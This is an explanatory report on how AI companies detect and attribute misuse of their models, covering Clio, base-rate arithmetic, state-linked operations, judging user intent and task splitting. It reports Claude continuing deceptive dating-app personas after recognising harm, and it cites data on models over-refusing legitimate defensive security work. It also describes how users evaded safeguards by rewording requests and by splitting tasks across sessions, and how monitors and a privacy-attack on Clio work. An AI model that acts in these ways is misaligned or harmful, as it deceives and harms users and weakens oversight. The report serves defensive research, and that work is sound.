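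Clio found one group of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic, from many different accounts. None of the conversations broke the usage policy, but investigators looked at the accounts, concluded that someone was running them together to abuse the service, and removed them. Another group of accounts used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. Anthropic generally doesn't ban an account for one such violation, but it banned these because they were coordinated. In a third case, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude.

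Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it detected several attempts at misuse that a search for matching text would have missed because of their formats. But it needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it would miss one person planning a single terrible act. Clio also can't determine what users intend, and it can group an innocent user with spammers. Anthropic therefore treated the groups as leads and did not ban accounts automatically based on them.

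### What followed Clio

In spring 2026, three outside research groups each used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic reported that the results depended heavily on how the researchers worded their questions, and that a badly phrased question could produce misleading categories. The researchers had trouble catching such errors because they couldn't read the conversations. Safety staff can catch them more easily because they can open flagged conversations. When a research study turns up violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its enforcement team.

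In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google built a similar system with stricter privacy protection. It uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes how Google later applied the system to requests for image generation and editing. Differential privacy suits public statistics but is a poor fit for enforcement, because a result that barely changes when one user is added or removed can't lead investigators to that user.

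Clio's protections have no such guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by planting conversations in its data. They extracted a target's medical history from up to 65% of the artificial medical chats they tested, knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and is looking at ways to reduce it. An outside audit of the research pilot had failed to identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors didn't consider an attacker who could both plant conversations and read the published results.

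The safety version of Clio has a related weakness, because the people under suspicion write the text its summarising model reads and could try to manipulate the summaries. Sumers and colleagues kept the exact wording of the summariser's instructions secret to make this harder.

### Narrowing a million accounts to a readable list

To use invented numbers, suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. It runs a detector on every account that flags 95% of the malicious ones and 1% of the rest. It then runs a second check on the flagged accounts, which again flags as malicious 90% of those that are and 1% of those that are not.

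| Stage | Malicious accounts | Innocent accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 100 | about 46% |

As in the network-scanner example, most users on the detector's list are innocent. If an investigator needs half an hour per account, the second check cuts the review time from about 5,000 hours to about 93, which makes the list usable.

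The effect is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the number of malicious accounts for each innocent one. Each check multiplies the odds by its detection rate divided by its false positive rate:

final odds = (100 / 999,900) × (0.95 / 0.01) × (0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 0.86

Odds of 0.86 to 1 correspond to a precision of about 46%. The first check multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 95, and the second multiplies them by 90. Together, the checks nearly offset the rarity of malicious accounts.

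Multiplying in this way is valid only if the two checks make their errors independently. If the second check is another model reading the same conversations, a security teacher who asks about malware all day will look suspicious to both, and so will a novelist writing about a hacker. If the second check flagged 20% of the innocent accounts instead of 1%, about 2,000 of them would remain and precision would be only 4%.

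A second check is most useful when it uses different evidence from the first. Anthropic compares an account's activity with typical use, looking for things like sudden spikes, and compares its internal data with outside threat reports. A match between an account and a known attacker's infrastructure, for example, depends little on whether the user writes like a hacker.

The second check also loses real cases. After both checks the provider has found about 86 of the 100 malicious accounts, down from 95.

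Published test scores can hide the base-rate problem, because test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic does. Pramod and colleagues report how much misuse a monitor catches while wrongly flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations. They avoid the F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and detection rate, because it changes with the share of harmful cases in the test. Their measure is fair for comparing monitors, but a 10% false positive rate across the million accounts would flag 99,990 innocent users.

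### From investigators back to classifiers

Human reviewers confirm or dismiss the ordinary cases that remain after this narrowing, and investigators handle the most serious ones. The investigators also take leads from partners and public sources, and those at Anthropic watch hacker forums and messaging platforms.

Companies use what reviewers learn to fix the classifiers. Anthropic also used Clio for this before any investigation began. A model rated how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5, and Tamkin and colleagues compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often the safety classifiers had flagged that group. The two measures agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), and the disagreements revealed specific faults. The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, probably because CVs are full of personal details,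 as well as security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

This comparison treats the model's score as correct, so it can't reveal kinds of misuse that both the model and the classifiers miss. Training a classifier on confirmed cases has a similar limitation, because it teaches the classifier to recognise the kinds of misuse the company already knows how to find.

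### A study of 832 banned accounts

Researchers can also study confirmed cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match the user's activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE, so the accounts are not a random sample of cyber bans.

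Anthropic summarized each account's activity and extracted the techniques from the summaries, which gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. The most common use of Claude was developing attack capabilities, which 574 accounts (69%) did, including 560 that developed malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others in a victim's network.

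Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, which added up the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Anthropic added the parts because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one part was zero. Someone who built working malware but had no known victim would then be scored as no risk.

Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, citing a shift towards activity inside networks that attackers have already entered. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

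Better detection could in principle explain the entire rise in the share of higher-risk accounts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use a service in each half of the year. In the first half, the company catches 400 of the low-risk group and 200 of the higher-risk group, so 33% of the caught accounts are higher-risk. In the second half, it gets better at spotting dangerous activity and catches 400 of the low-risk group and 510 of the higher-risk group. The share is now 56%, though the attackers haven't changed. The shift in techniques is some evidence that detection doesn't explain the entire rise, but that evidence comes from the same caught accounts.

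### Why counting techniques failed

A wide range of techniques now barely helps security teams identify skilled, well-funded attackers, though they have often relied on it. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The model can supply techniques that the user has never learned.

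The technique count was also a poor guide to danger. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounted for only about 7% of the variation in risk. The clearest example is GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. It received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users. Guru and colleagues attribute the danger to the way the attackers had set up Claude to carry out one stage after another with little human involvement, a setup for which ATT&CK has no entry.

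Lateral movement was a better marker. The accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Part of this gap may exist because the scoring gives such techniques a high weight. Anthropic responded by expanding its classifiers and probes to detect the techniques associated with high scores, and it started work on signals for attacks that run largely on their own.

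The 832 accounts can't show how common cyber misuse is among Claude's users, what share of it Anthropic catches, or how undetected attackers behave. If the most careful attackers reveal less to the model, they are less likely to get caught and, if caught, less likely to leave enough detail for the study. The selection probably also inflates the number of techniques per account, since people who did a lot with Claude left more to map. Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they support this with the changing share of higher-risk accounts, which doesn't measure the total number of attackers.

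### The radio station in Bangui

In the spring of 2026, someone paid a little over €20 a month each for ordinary subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude. All Eyes on Wagner (2026), an investigative project that follows the Russian mercenary company Wagner, obtained two of the invoices, which listed a flat in Madrid's tourist district as the billing address. The two email addresses led to other online accounts, all of which led to one man.

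The investigators identified him as Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. Politology had been Wagner's influence arm, and according to leaked documents obtained by the newspaper *The Continent*, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took control of it after Wagner's leader died in 2023. One invoice carried the name of a man who had recently worked at the French embassy in Bangui, the Central African capital. Media outlets linked to Politology had run a smear campaign against him.

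All Eyes on Wagner gave the information to both companies. OpenAI connected the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, some of them no longer active, and suspended them. The users had mostly asked for translations, summaries of press coverage of the country, and research using public sources. Anthropic confirmed that it had received the tip and was still investigating when All Eyes on Wagner published its findings on July 7.

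Anthropic gave its own account two months later in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), where it calls the case GTG-04001. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, an internal label investigators use to track a threat actor whether or not they know who it is. Anthropic found a Russian speaker in Bangui who used Claude to run daily content for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo, in coordination with Russian state media. The user told Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories and to remove signs that a machine had written them.

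Most of this looked like the work of a local journalist. All Eyes on Wagner observes that summarising, translating and writing articles are not tasks that "would immediately trigger any safeguards". Other requests in the same account were much more revealing:

- The user had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, then score the staff's articles and recommend whom to fire. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in the scores, the user gave it a neutral name and carried on.
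- The user kept updated records on opposition politicians.
- The user produced forged documents in the name of the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry.
- The user asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to a version with anonymous sources.

Anthropic says the outside tip started its review, though a refusal or a forged document might have drawn attention on its own. Like Microsoft's leads in 2024, the tip made even routine translations worth checking.

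Anthropic removed the account and barred the organisation behind it. It also built automated detection based on the operation's behaviour, to catch similar operations without waiting for a tip. Its own systems had already found some comparable cases, including a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian elections and four accounts that wrote for Russian state media.

### How sure investigators are

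Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation, made with a stated level of confidence. In the Bangui case, it depends on three links. The email addresses and invoices tie the account to a person. Earlier reporting and the work itself tie the person to Politology. The leaked documents tie Politology to the SVR. Any one of these links could be wrong even if the others are right, and the operation would still be covert propaganda if the SVR were not behind it.

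Anthropic "assesses" that the user was Politology's local media coordinator. The word usually means a conclusion drawn from evidence that falls short of proof. Forbidden Stories, an investigative journalism organisation, and its partners analysed leaked documents that describe the radio station as a key part of the Russian campaign. The documents include a budget of nearly $100,000 for May 2024, part of which went to the station. The station had dismissed an earlier report by Forbidden Stories as "false allegations".

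These sources aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. All Eyes on Wagner had worked with Forbidden Stories on Politology, and Anthropic relied on All Eyes on Wagner for the station's history and to confirm identities. Anthropic's separate contribution is the conversations, which show someone doing the job that the other sources describe.

Analysts commonly rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, depending on the quality of the evidence and how well separate sources agree. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the four accounts writing for Russian state media had supplied text that those outlets published. Investigators had found a Sputnik Africa post that matched Claude's output word for word. Anthropic was more guarded about GTG-20006, a group that spied on Ukrainian and European governments. It says its attribution is "consistent with public reporting"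 that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group.

Sometimes investigators can identify only some of those behind an operation. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency because the sites, which posed as unrelated newsrooms, shared the same hosting setup. It couldn't confirm which customers had paid for the articles and found no evidence that a government was directing the work. In another case, three Iranian users hid their location but repeatedly named their employers in conversation, and their documents carried official branding.

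Attackers' skill also used to help investigators identify them, because only well-funded groups could run certain operations. Anthropic says sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is responsible, which is consistent with the findings about techniques from the 832 accounts. Investigators have to rely more on payment records, infrastructure, published text and users' mistakes.

A company needs much less certainty to ban an account than to accuse someone publicly. Anthropic could remove the advertising agency's account without knowing who its customers were, because mass-producing fake news violates the usage policy no matter who pays for it.

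## Judging whether the purpose is malicious

Most purpose-based rules are harder to apply than the ban on mass-produced fake news. Investigators usually have to work out what a user is trying to achieve, and often can't tell from the wording of a request. In a user study for *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), many people weren't sure whether a model should refuse requests that could have come from either a malicious or a legitimate user.

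Investigators therefore look at other evidence, such as who owns the target, what the user is hiding, whom they work for, and what they ask for over time, though some of this evidence is weaker than it looks.

### What users say about their purpose

An innocent explanation is easy to invent. An intruder who wants a tool to scan a hospital's network can claim to work for the hospital's security team, so the claim should barely reduce an investigator's suspicion. An admission of malicious intent is much stronger evidence, since few legitimate users would pretend to be criminals, apart from an occasional novelist or safety tester. But admissions mostly expose careless people. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 report that open malice often suggests a user isn't very sophisticated.

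Models tend to give the stated purpose too much weight. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests that asked for identical actions and differed only in their opening words. All three refused one and carried out the other.

Truthfully explaining a legitimate purpose can make a model more likely to refuse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) examines 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague, watered-down answers as refusals. They refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they had permission or belonged to the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest.

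Students may have mentioned permission more often when a task sounded dangerous. To check, the researchers reworded requests to remove the mention of permission, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they reworded requests that the models had already refused, so the refusal rate could only fall or stay the same.

The models' suspicion has some basis, because people attempting jailbreaks often claim to be security researchers. If intruders claim permission twice as often as legitimate users do, the claim should double the odds that someone is an intruder. But the study measures only how much the suspicion hinders defenders. It included no intruders, so it can't show whether the suspicion stops them. It also tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may behave differently.

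Investigators can sometimes check a user's claims against the work they request. A user in China, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-17001, posed as an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector. But the user had Claude draft, in Chinese, a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a specification for the system that aims and times an anti-torpedo weapon. The specification was meant to win over a Chinese defence manufacturer. Anthropic concluded that the user probably worked with such a manufacturer and hoped to supply the Chinese navy, though it couldn't identify the organisation.

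Someone who saw only a request to criticise one draft, or to summarise public reports about American systems, might have believed the cover story, but the full set of documents contradicted it. The story also shouldn't have mattered, because Anthropic forbids weapons design even for lawful manufacturers, which makes the rule much easier to enforce against people who lie about who they are.

### Who owns the target

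Ownership is the closest thing to a factual test in cybersecurity, since Anthropic's policy allows people to probe systems that they own or have permission to test. An investigator can look up who runs a network and compare the name with the customer's employer. The names can match even when an employee is acting without permission or a thief is using the employee's account. They can also differ for legitimate reasons, since penetration testers work on other people's systems for a living.

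Models rarely work out for themselves that a task targets a real system and then refuse it. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, gave eight models security tasks involving websites in government, healthcare, power and transport. In the tests built around real production sites, they wanted the model to examine the target, recognise that it was real, and refuse. The models did this in only 18 of 800 runs. GPT-5.2 refused most often, in 62 of its 100 runs, but it had examined the target first in only 13 of those 62.

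The opposite mistake was also common. Three models, including GPT-5.2, refused every task on harmless practice sites that carried a real site's address, because they reacted to the address rather than the content.

A model that examines its target carefully can learn what the target is, but not whether the owner has agreed to the attack. Jones and colleagues accept that agents can't reliably verify this agreement. They propose that models always refuse to attack critical infrastructure and always help with obvious practice targets. Everything else would depend on context, and they acknowledge that this leaves most security work undecided.

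### Concealment and institutional ties

Plenty of honest people hide their location or use a throwaway email address to protect their privacy, though both look suspicious. Anthropic's regional rules also give anyone in an unsupported country a reason to hide where they are, even if they only want help with office work. These signs are therefore better evidence that someone is breaking the regional rules than that they have a malicious purpose.

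Hiding the nature of the work from someone who would object to it is stronger evidence of a malicious purpose. In a case Anthropic calls GTG-27006, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. The user said that some magnetic sensors were for civilian biomedical work, and the emails to suppliers described the buyer only as an unnamed research organisation.

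Anthropic acknowledges that each request seemed mundane. But the user also had Claude write briefings for the bureau's director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. The briefings are unusually good evidence because the user had no obvious reason to mislead the director. However, they are stronger evidence of sanctions evasion than of military use. For some orders, Anthropic couldn't confirm that the final customer had any connection to the Russian government or defence industry.

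Institutional ties can help show what a piece of work is for. If a police unit that monitors dissidents asks for a list of activists, its purpose is fairly clear. A research institute is harder to judge, because most of what it does may be harmless. In one biology case, a link to a military institute helped persuade Anthropic to investigate further. But when the company searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

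A user's purpose can also differ from their institution's. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An investigator who read every message from one of these scientists might correctly conclude that the scientist meant no harm, and still miss the weapons programme.

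### What a sequence of requests adds

A longer record makes a harmful plan easier to recognise, even if every step in it looks harmless. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI monitors can recognise such a plan from the innocent-looking steps that come before the harmful action. The monitors did better as the share of these steps they saw rose from 40% to 100%. People did well, averaging 0.907, so the steps evidently contained enough information for a careful reader to recognise the plan.

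The monitors struggled most with politics and daily life, where it is often less clear what counts as harmful. They improved with longer records, so a provider that waits for more steps will judge the purpose better, but the user will have received more help by then.

### Adding the evidence up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000,000 people ask for a network scanner and 1,000 of them are intruders. Before looking at any evidence, the odds that a given user is an intruder are 1 to 999. An investigator then learns two things about one user:

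- The network belongs to a company with no visible connection to the user. This is true of 40% of intruders and 2% of legitimate users, so it is 20 times likelier among intruders.
- The user wants the company's staff not to notice the scan. This is true of 25% of intruders and 0.5% of legitimate users, so it is 50 times likelier among intruders.

If the two signs are unrelated, the investigator can multiply:

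odds = (1 / 999) × 20 × 50 ≈ 1

The odds are now about even, up from one in a thousand, because about 100 intruders and 100 legitimate users would show both signs. That increase justifies a closer look, but a company that banned everyone with both signs would be wrong about half the time.

The signs are probably related, however. Penetration testers work on other companies' networks, and their clients often want to know whether the staff will notice. If every legitimate user who wants to go unnoticed is such a tester, then the 0.5% of legitimate users who show the second sign, almost 5,000 people, all show the first as well. There are still only 100 intruders with both signs, so the odds that a user with both is an intruder are about 1 to 50.

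In this version, once the investigator knows that the network belongs to someone else, the wish to go unnoticed is no further evidence of malice. Among users who target someone else's network, a quarter of the intruders want to avoid notice, and so do a quarter of the legitimate users. The general rule is to ask how much more likely a new sign is among malicious users *who already show the earlier signs* than among legitimate users who also show them. Multiplying the original figures of 20 and 50 counts twice the fact that the user may be a hired tester.

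It's easy to make the same mistake with concealment. Someone may use a throwaway email address, a hidden location and a false name all because they decided to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so these aren't three separate reasons to suspect an attack.

Real investigators also don't have such neat figures, since they can measure how common a sign is only among the malicious users they have caught.

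Published test results give a rough idea of how much one automated signal can contribute. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe that reads a model's internal activations as it works. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless records, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful test passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Dividing 93.1 by 5 gives about 19, close to the invented figure of 20 for an unrelated target. (The two percentages count slightly different things, so this is only approximate.)

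If one user in 1,000 is malicious, a user flagged by a signal that strong has about a 2% chance of being malicious. The probe is also trained to recognise harmful requests and harmful help, not a user's purpose.

### Purposes that no single exchange reveals

Sometimes the evidence needed to judge a user's purpose lies outside their conversations with the model. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a China-based studio was using Claude to run fake people on a network of more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. The apps advertised their service as fully human and charged users for messages and matches. The studio also paid real people to appear on video calls, which made the fake ones seem genuine. Anthropic calls this case GTG-15001.

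A single exchange looked like one from an ordinary companion app, in which a customer knowingly chats with an invented character. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible in any exchange. That may slightly understate what the safeguards could have caught, because the studio's instructions told the characters never to admit they were automated and to deflect requests for photos, which might have raised suspicion. Still, a companion app could give similar instructions to keep a character believable. The crucial difference is whether the customer knows the character is invented, and a reviewer would have to look at the app or its advertising to find that out.

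Recognising harm did not always lead Claude to stop. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character, including in some where users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

The Iranian surveillance case, GTG-34007, shows a different gap. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units, which it tied with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security bodies. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many of the requests to build surveillance software.

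Some of that software looks ordinary to someone who sees only part of it. One unit had Claude build a web interface for a case-management system, a type of program that hospitals and law firms also use. But a person's file in this system recorded their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and included a tab headed "action". The unit also analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected the identities of social media users.

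The purpose was only thinly hidden. A system that only looks for requests to profile dissidents will miss it, but a reviewer who asks what the finished software does has a good chance of finding it. There are few innocent reasons to build a database of citizens' beliefs with a button for action, or to disguise a surveillance tool as a religious one.

### When the whole project has two uses

Even an investigator who reads and understands an entire biology research plan may still not know whether its purpose is harmful, because the same findings may help people who want to cure a disease and people who want to cause one. Anthropic describes several such cases in its September report. It withholds the names of the institutions and countries, and says of the scientists involved, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

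One researcher used Claude for several weeks to plan and analyse work on bird flu. Such research can help identify dangerous natural strains early, but it can also produce knowledge or material that makes a deliberate release or a laboratory accident more dangerous. The researcher belonged to a credible institution but had disguised their location and signed up with an anonymous email address. These facts are equally consistent with a weapons programme and with a scientist working in a country where Claude is not offered.

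Anthropic limited the harm without determining whether the researcher's purpose was malicious. Its classifiers blocked this research on the stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the help these models gave was mostly clerical.

In another case, someone used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The application proposed weakening a poxvirus to study how these viruses evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because it focused on weakening the virus, although the results would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to evade the immune system.

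The account belonged to a reseller relay, a service that passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts that hide who the customers are, and more than a dozen unrelated customers were using it. It looked highly suspicious because it had a randomly generated email address and links to a network of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. But the relay was responsible for the concealment, so it reveals little about the aims of the customer who wrote the grant application, except that they were willing to buy access this way.

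The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom components and a system for improving them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered components that cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme, mostly with medical aims, and asked Claude to describe some of the toxins vaguely in progress reports. That request is a warning sign, but a scientist might also make it to protect unpublished work from competitors.

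Anthropic deliberately lets most of this work through its classifiers, which are meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably tell a user's purpose when the work is highly technical and has both good and bad uses. It therefore wants to offer its most powerful biology capabilities only to users whose identity and work it has checked.

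The conclusion is convincing for these cases, but it doesn't extend to every forbidden purpose. Reading more conversations helps when investigators lack context, as they did with the dating apps and the Iranian software, where more context resolved the doubt. It is a poor way to resolve doubt about work like the venom catalogue. Investigators had a great deal of context in that case, and the doubt remained because the finished work would have both uses.

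### Banning without proving a purpose

Anthropic banned both toxin researchers in May 2026 for breaking its regional rules, so it could act without deciding whether they had done anything malicious. Where a customer is based and who owns the customer's organisation are factual questions that can be answered without interpreting a research plan.

A regional ban is also a poor substitute for judging purpose if the company is worried about the research itself. The ban stops only researchers in unsupported countries, and a scientist in a supported country could carry out the same venom project without breaking the regional rules.

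The Russian buyer, the Chinese anti-torpedo designer and the Iranian units in the report all broke both the usage policy and the regional rules. In those cases the company judged the purpose, and the regional rules gave it a second reason for a ban. For the toxin researchers, the company cites only the regional rules, so their bans are not confirmed cases of biological misuse.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

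If purpose is so hard to establish, a company can ask what an answer would let someone do, whoever receives it. Linder and colleagues apply this idea to cybersecurity. Their experts ignored the stated purpose and rated each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much expertise the work requires
- how much it would help a defender
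- how often legitimate users ask for it

A company can then set its own rules, for example by allowing only requests with low risk and at least a moderate defensive benefit. With this method, changing the preamble doesn't change the decision. But the method depends on ratings that experts don't always agree on, and it assesses each prompt separately, so it can miss an attack spread over many requests.

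OpenAI trains its models on a related principle. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes it depend too heavily on how the user presents a request. OpenAI's older model o3 gave a detailed answer to a technical question about setting off pyrotechnic material, but refused when the same question sounded slightly more sinister, even though the information would have carried the same risk in both cases.

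Under the newer method, the model can answer in full, give general guidance without the dangerous details, or decline and suggest something safer. During training, it receives a reward for each answer:

reward = *h* × *s*

Here *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it follows the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer has *s* = 0 and gets no reward. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it gets a small reward. If a general explanation scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, its reward is 0.6, and training makes the model more likely to give that kind of answer than either of the other two.

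OpenAI still takes purpose into account to some extent. If a user openly says they intend to cause harm, the model should refuse to give them even general information that it would give to someone else. This is sensible, since an admission is one of the few statements about purpose that deserve much weight.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3, and to malicious prompts 10 points more often. But GPT-5 was also better than o3 in many other ways, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the training.

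A second experiment is more informative because it compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The new model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe as the old one on other prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe and 87% of the old one's. Helpfulness improved more than safety did. Reviewers found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old one in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

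The researchers also tested 620 prompts related to biological risks. In the controlled comparison, the new method was no safer than refusal training, but it was more helpful. GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3. Of its answers that graders judged unsafe, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

General answers can still be unsafe, though. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, and tested 20 models on them. They also reworded every dual-use prompt four times without changing its meaning. On average, the models answered all five wordings safely in 53% of the sets and unsafely in 21%. In the other 25%, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording, the same weakness OpenAI had criticised in refusal training.

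When models responded to a dual-use prompt with a general discussion, the language model grading them judged the answer unsafe 58% of the time, slightly more often than when models answered directly (52%). A general answer can still be unsafe if, for example, it reveals where a system is weak. But the models may have saved their general answers for the riskiest prompts, so the difference doesn't show that leaving out details makes an answer more dangerous. When models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that, the grader judged only 19% of the answers unsafe. These percentages are approximate, because the grader disagreed with human annotators most on dual-use prompts.

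Uppaal and colleagues also tested whether models recognised risks that they had failed to act on. They went back to the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and asked it what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models still answered that no limits were needed. Others, notably GPT-5.4, often chose a restricted answer or a refusal, although they had given unsafe details the first time. Better inference of purpose wouldn't fix a model's failure to act on a risk it already recognises.

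Only the dual-use prompts are ambiguous. The wording of the benign and malicious versions reveals their purpose, which makes that part of the test easier than real enforcement. A model that handles both correctly would still fully help an intruder who sends the benign version. Judging the answer limits what the intruder can gain by lying, at least if the information itself is dangerous.

The content of a request often doesn't show whether its purpose is malicious. A friendly message on a dating app is harmless text, and so is an email asking a supplier for the price of a sensor. No amount of care over the content of each answer would have stopped the fake dating profiles or the sanctions evasion, because the harm came from what the users did with thousands of ordinary answers.

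## When work is split across sessions, accounts and models

The dating apps escaped notice because each of their exchanges looked ordinary. Other users create that situation on purpose through task splitting, in which they divide a forbidden project into parts that each look harmless and combine the answers elsewhere. A better classifier doesn't solve this problem if it still sees one request at a time. Legitimate users ask for the same parts, so blocking a part would mostly hurt them.

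Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 100,000 is working on a forbidden project that needs three pieces of help. That user asks for all three, while 2% of legitimate users ask for any given one. Each request is then 50 times likelier to come from the malicious user, but on its own it only raises the odds from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,000. If legitimate users' reasons for asking are unrelated, the three requests together give:

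odds = (1 / 99,999) × 50 × 50 × 50 ≈ 1.25

The user is now more likely than not to be malicious, but only someone who knows that all three requests came from the same person can calculate this.

Whether a provider can see the whole project depends on how the user divided the work. If the parts are in several sessions on one account, the provider can put them together if it keeps records. If they are in many accounts at one provider, it also has to work out that the accounts belong together. If they are spread across several providers, no single provider can see the whole project, however good its records are.

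### Several sessions

In a case Anthropic calls GTG-30006, an Iranian threat actor used free Claude accounts to build malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were plainly malicious. The safeguards were less consistent once the actor split the work into smaller tasks over later sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude refused those smaller tasks, so the size of the drop is unknown.

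The refusals were useful evidence, because harmless-looking programming tasks deserve a closer look when they come from someone who has already openly asked for malware. A check that starts afresh with each session can't take those refusals into account. Even a record of one account would have been incomplete, because the actor worked through 16 organisations, each with a single operator.

A cell in northern Yemen, GTG-87001, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. The cell was working on three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a long-range ballistic missile. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of its requests. The members hid what the software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed their full intent.

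Anthropic found the cell through its own investigations into suspected weapons development and banned the accounts. By then the cell had test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the members asked Claude to help find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon.

The attackers behind GTG-1002, the espionage campaign with the maximum risk score, also split up their work. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that they gave Claude small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and that Anthropic uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

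### Monitors that remember earlier requests

Researchers have tested automated monitors that do some of this combining. Pramod and colleagues built a set of about 6,200 artificial transcripts, including 582 in which a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. The table shows results for four monitors, all running on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. Each was allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

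| What the monitor judges | Split tasks caught | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The model's latest message, seen alone | 78.4% | 33.4% |
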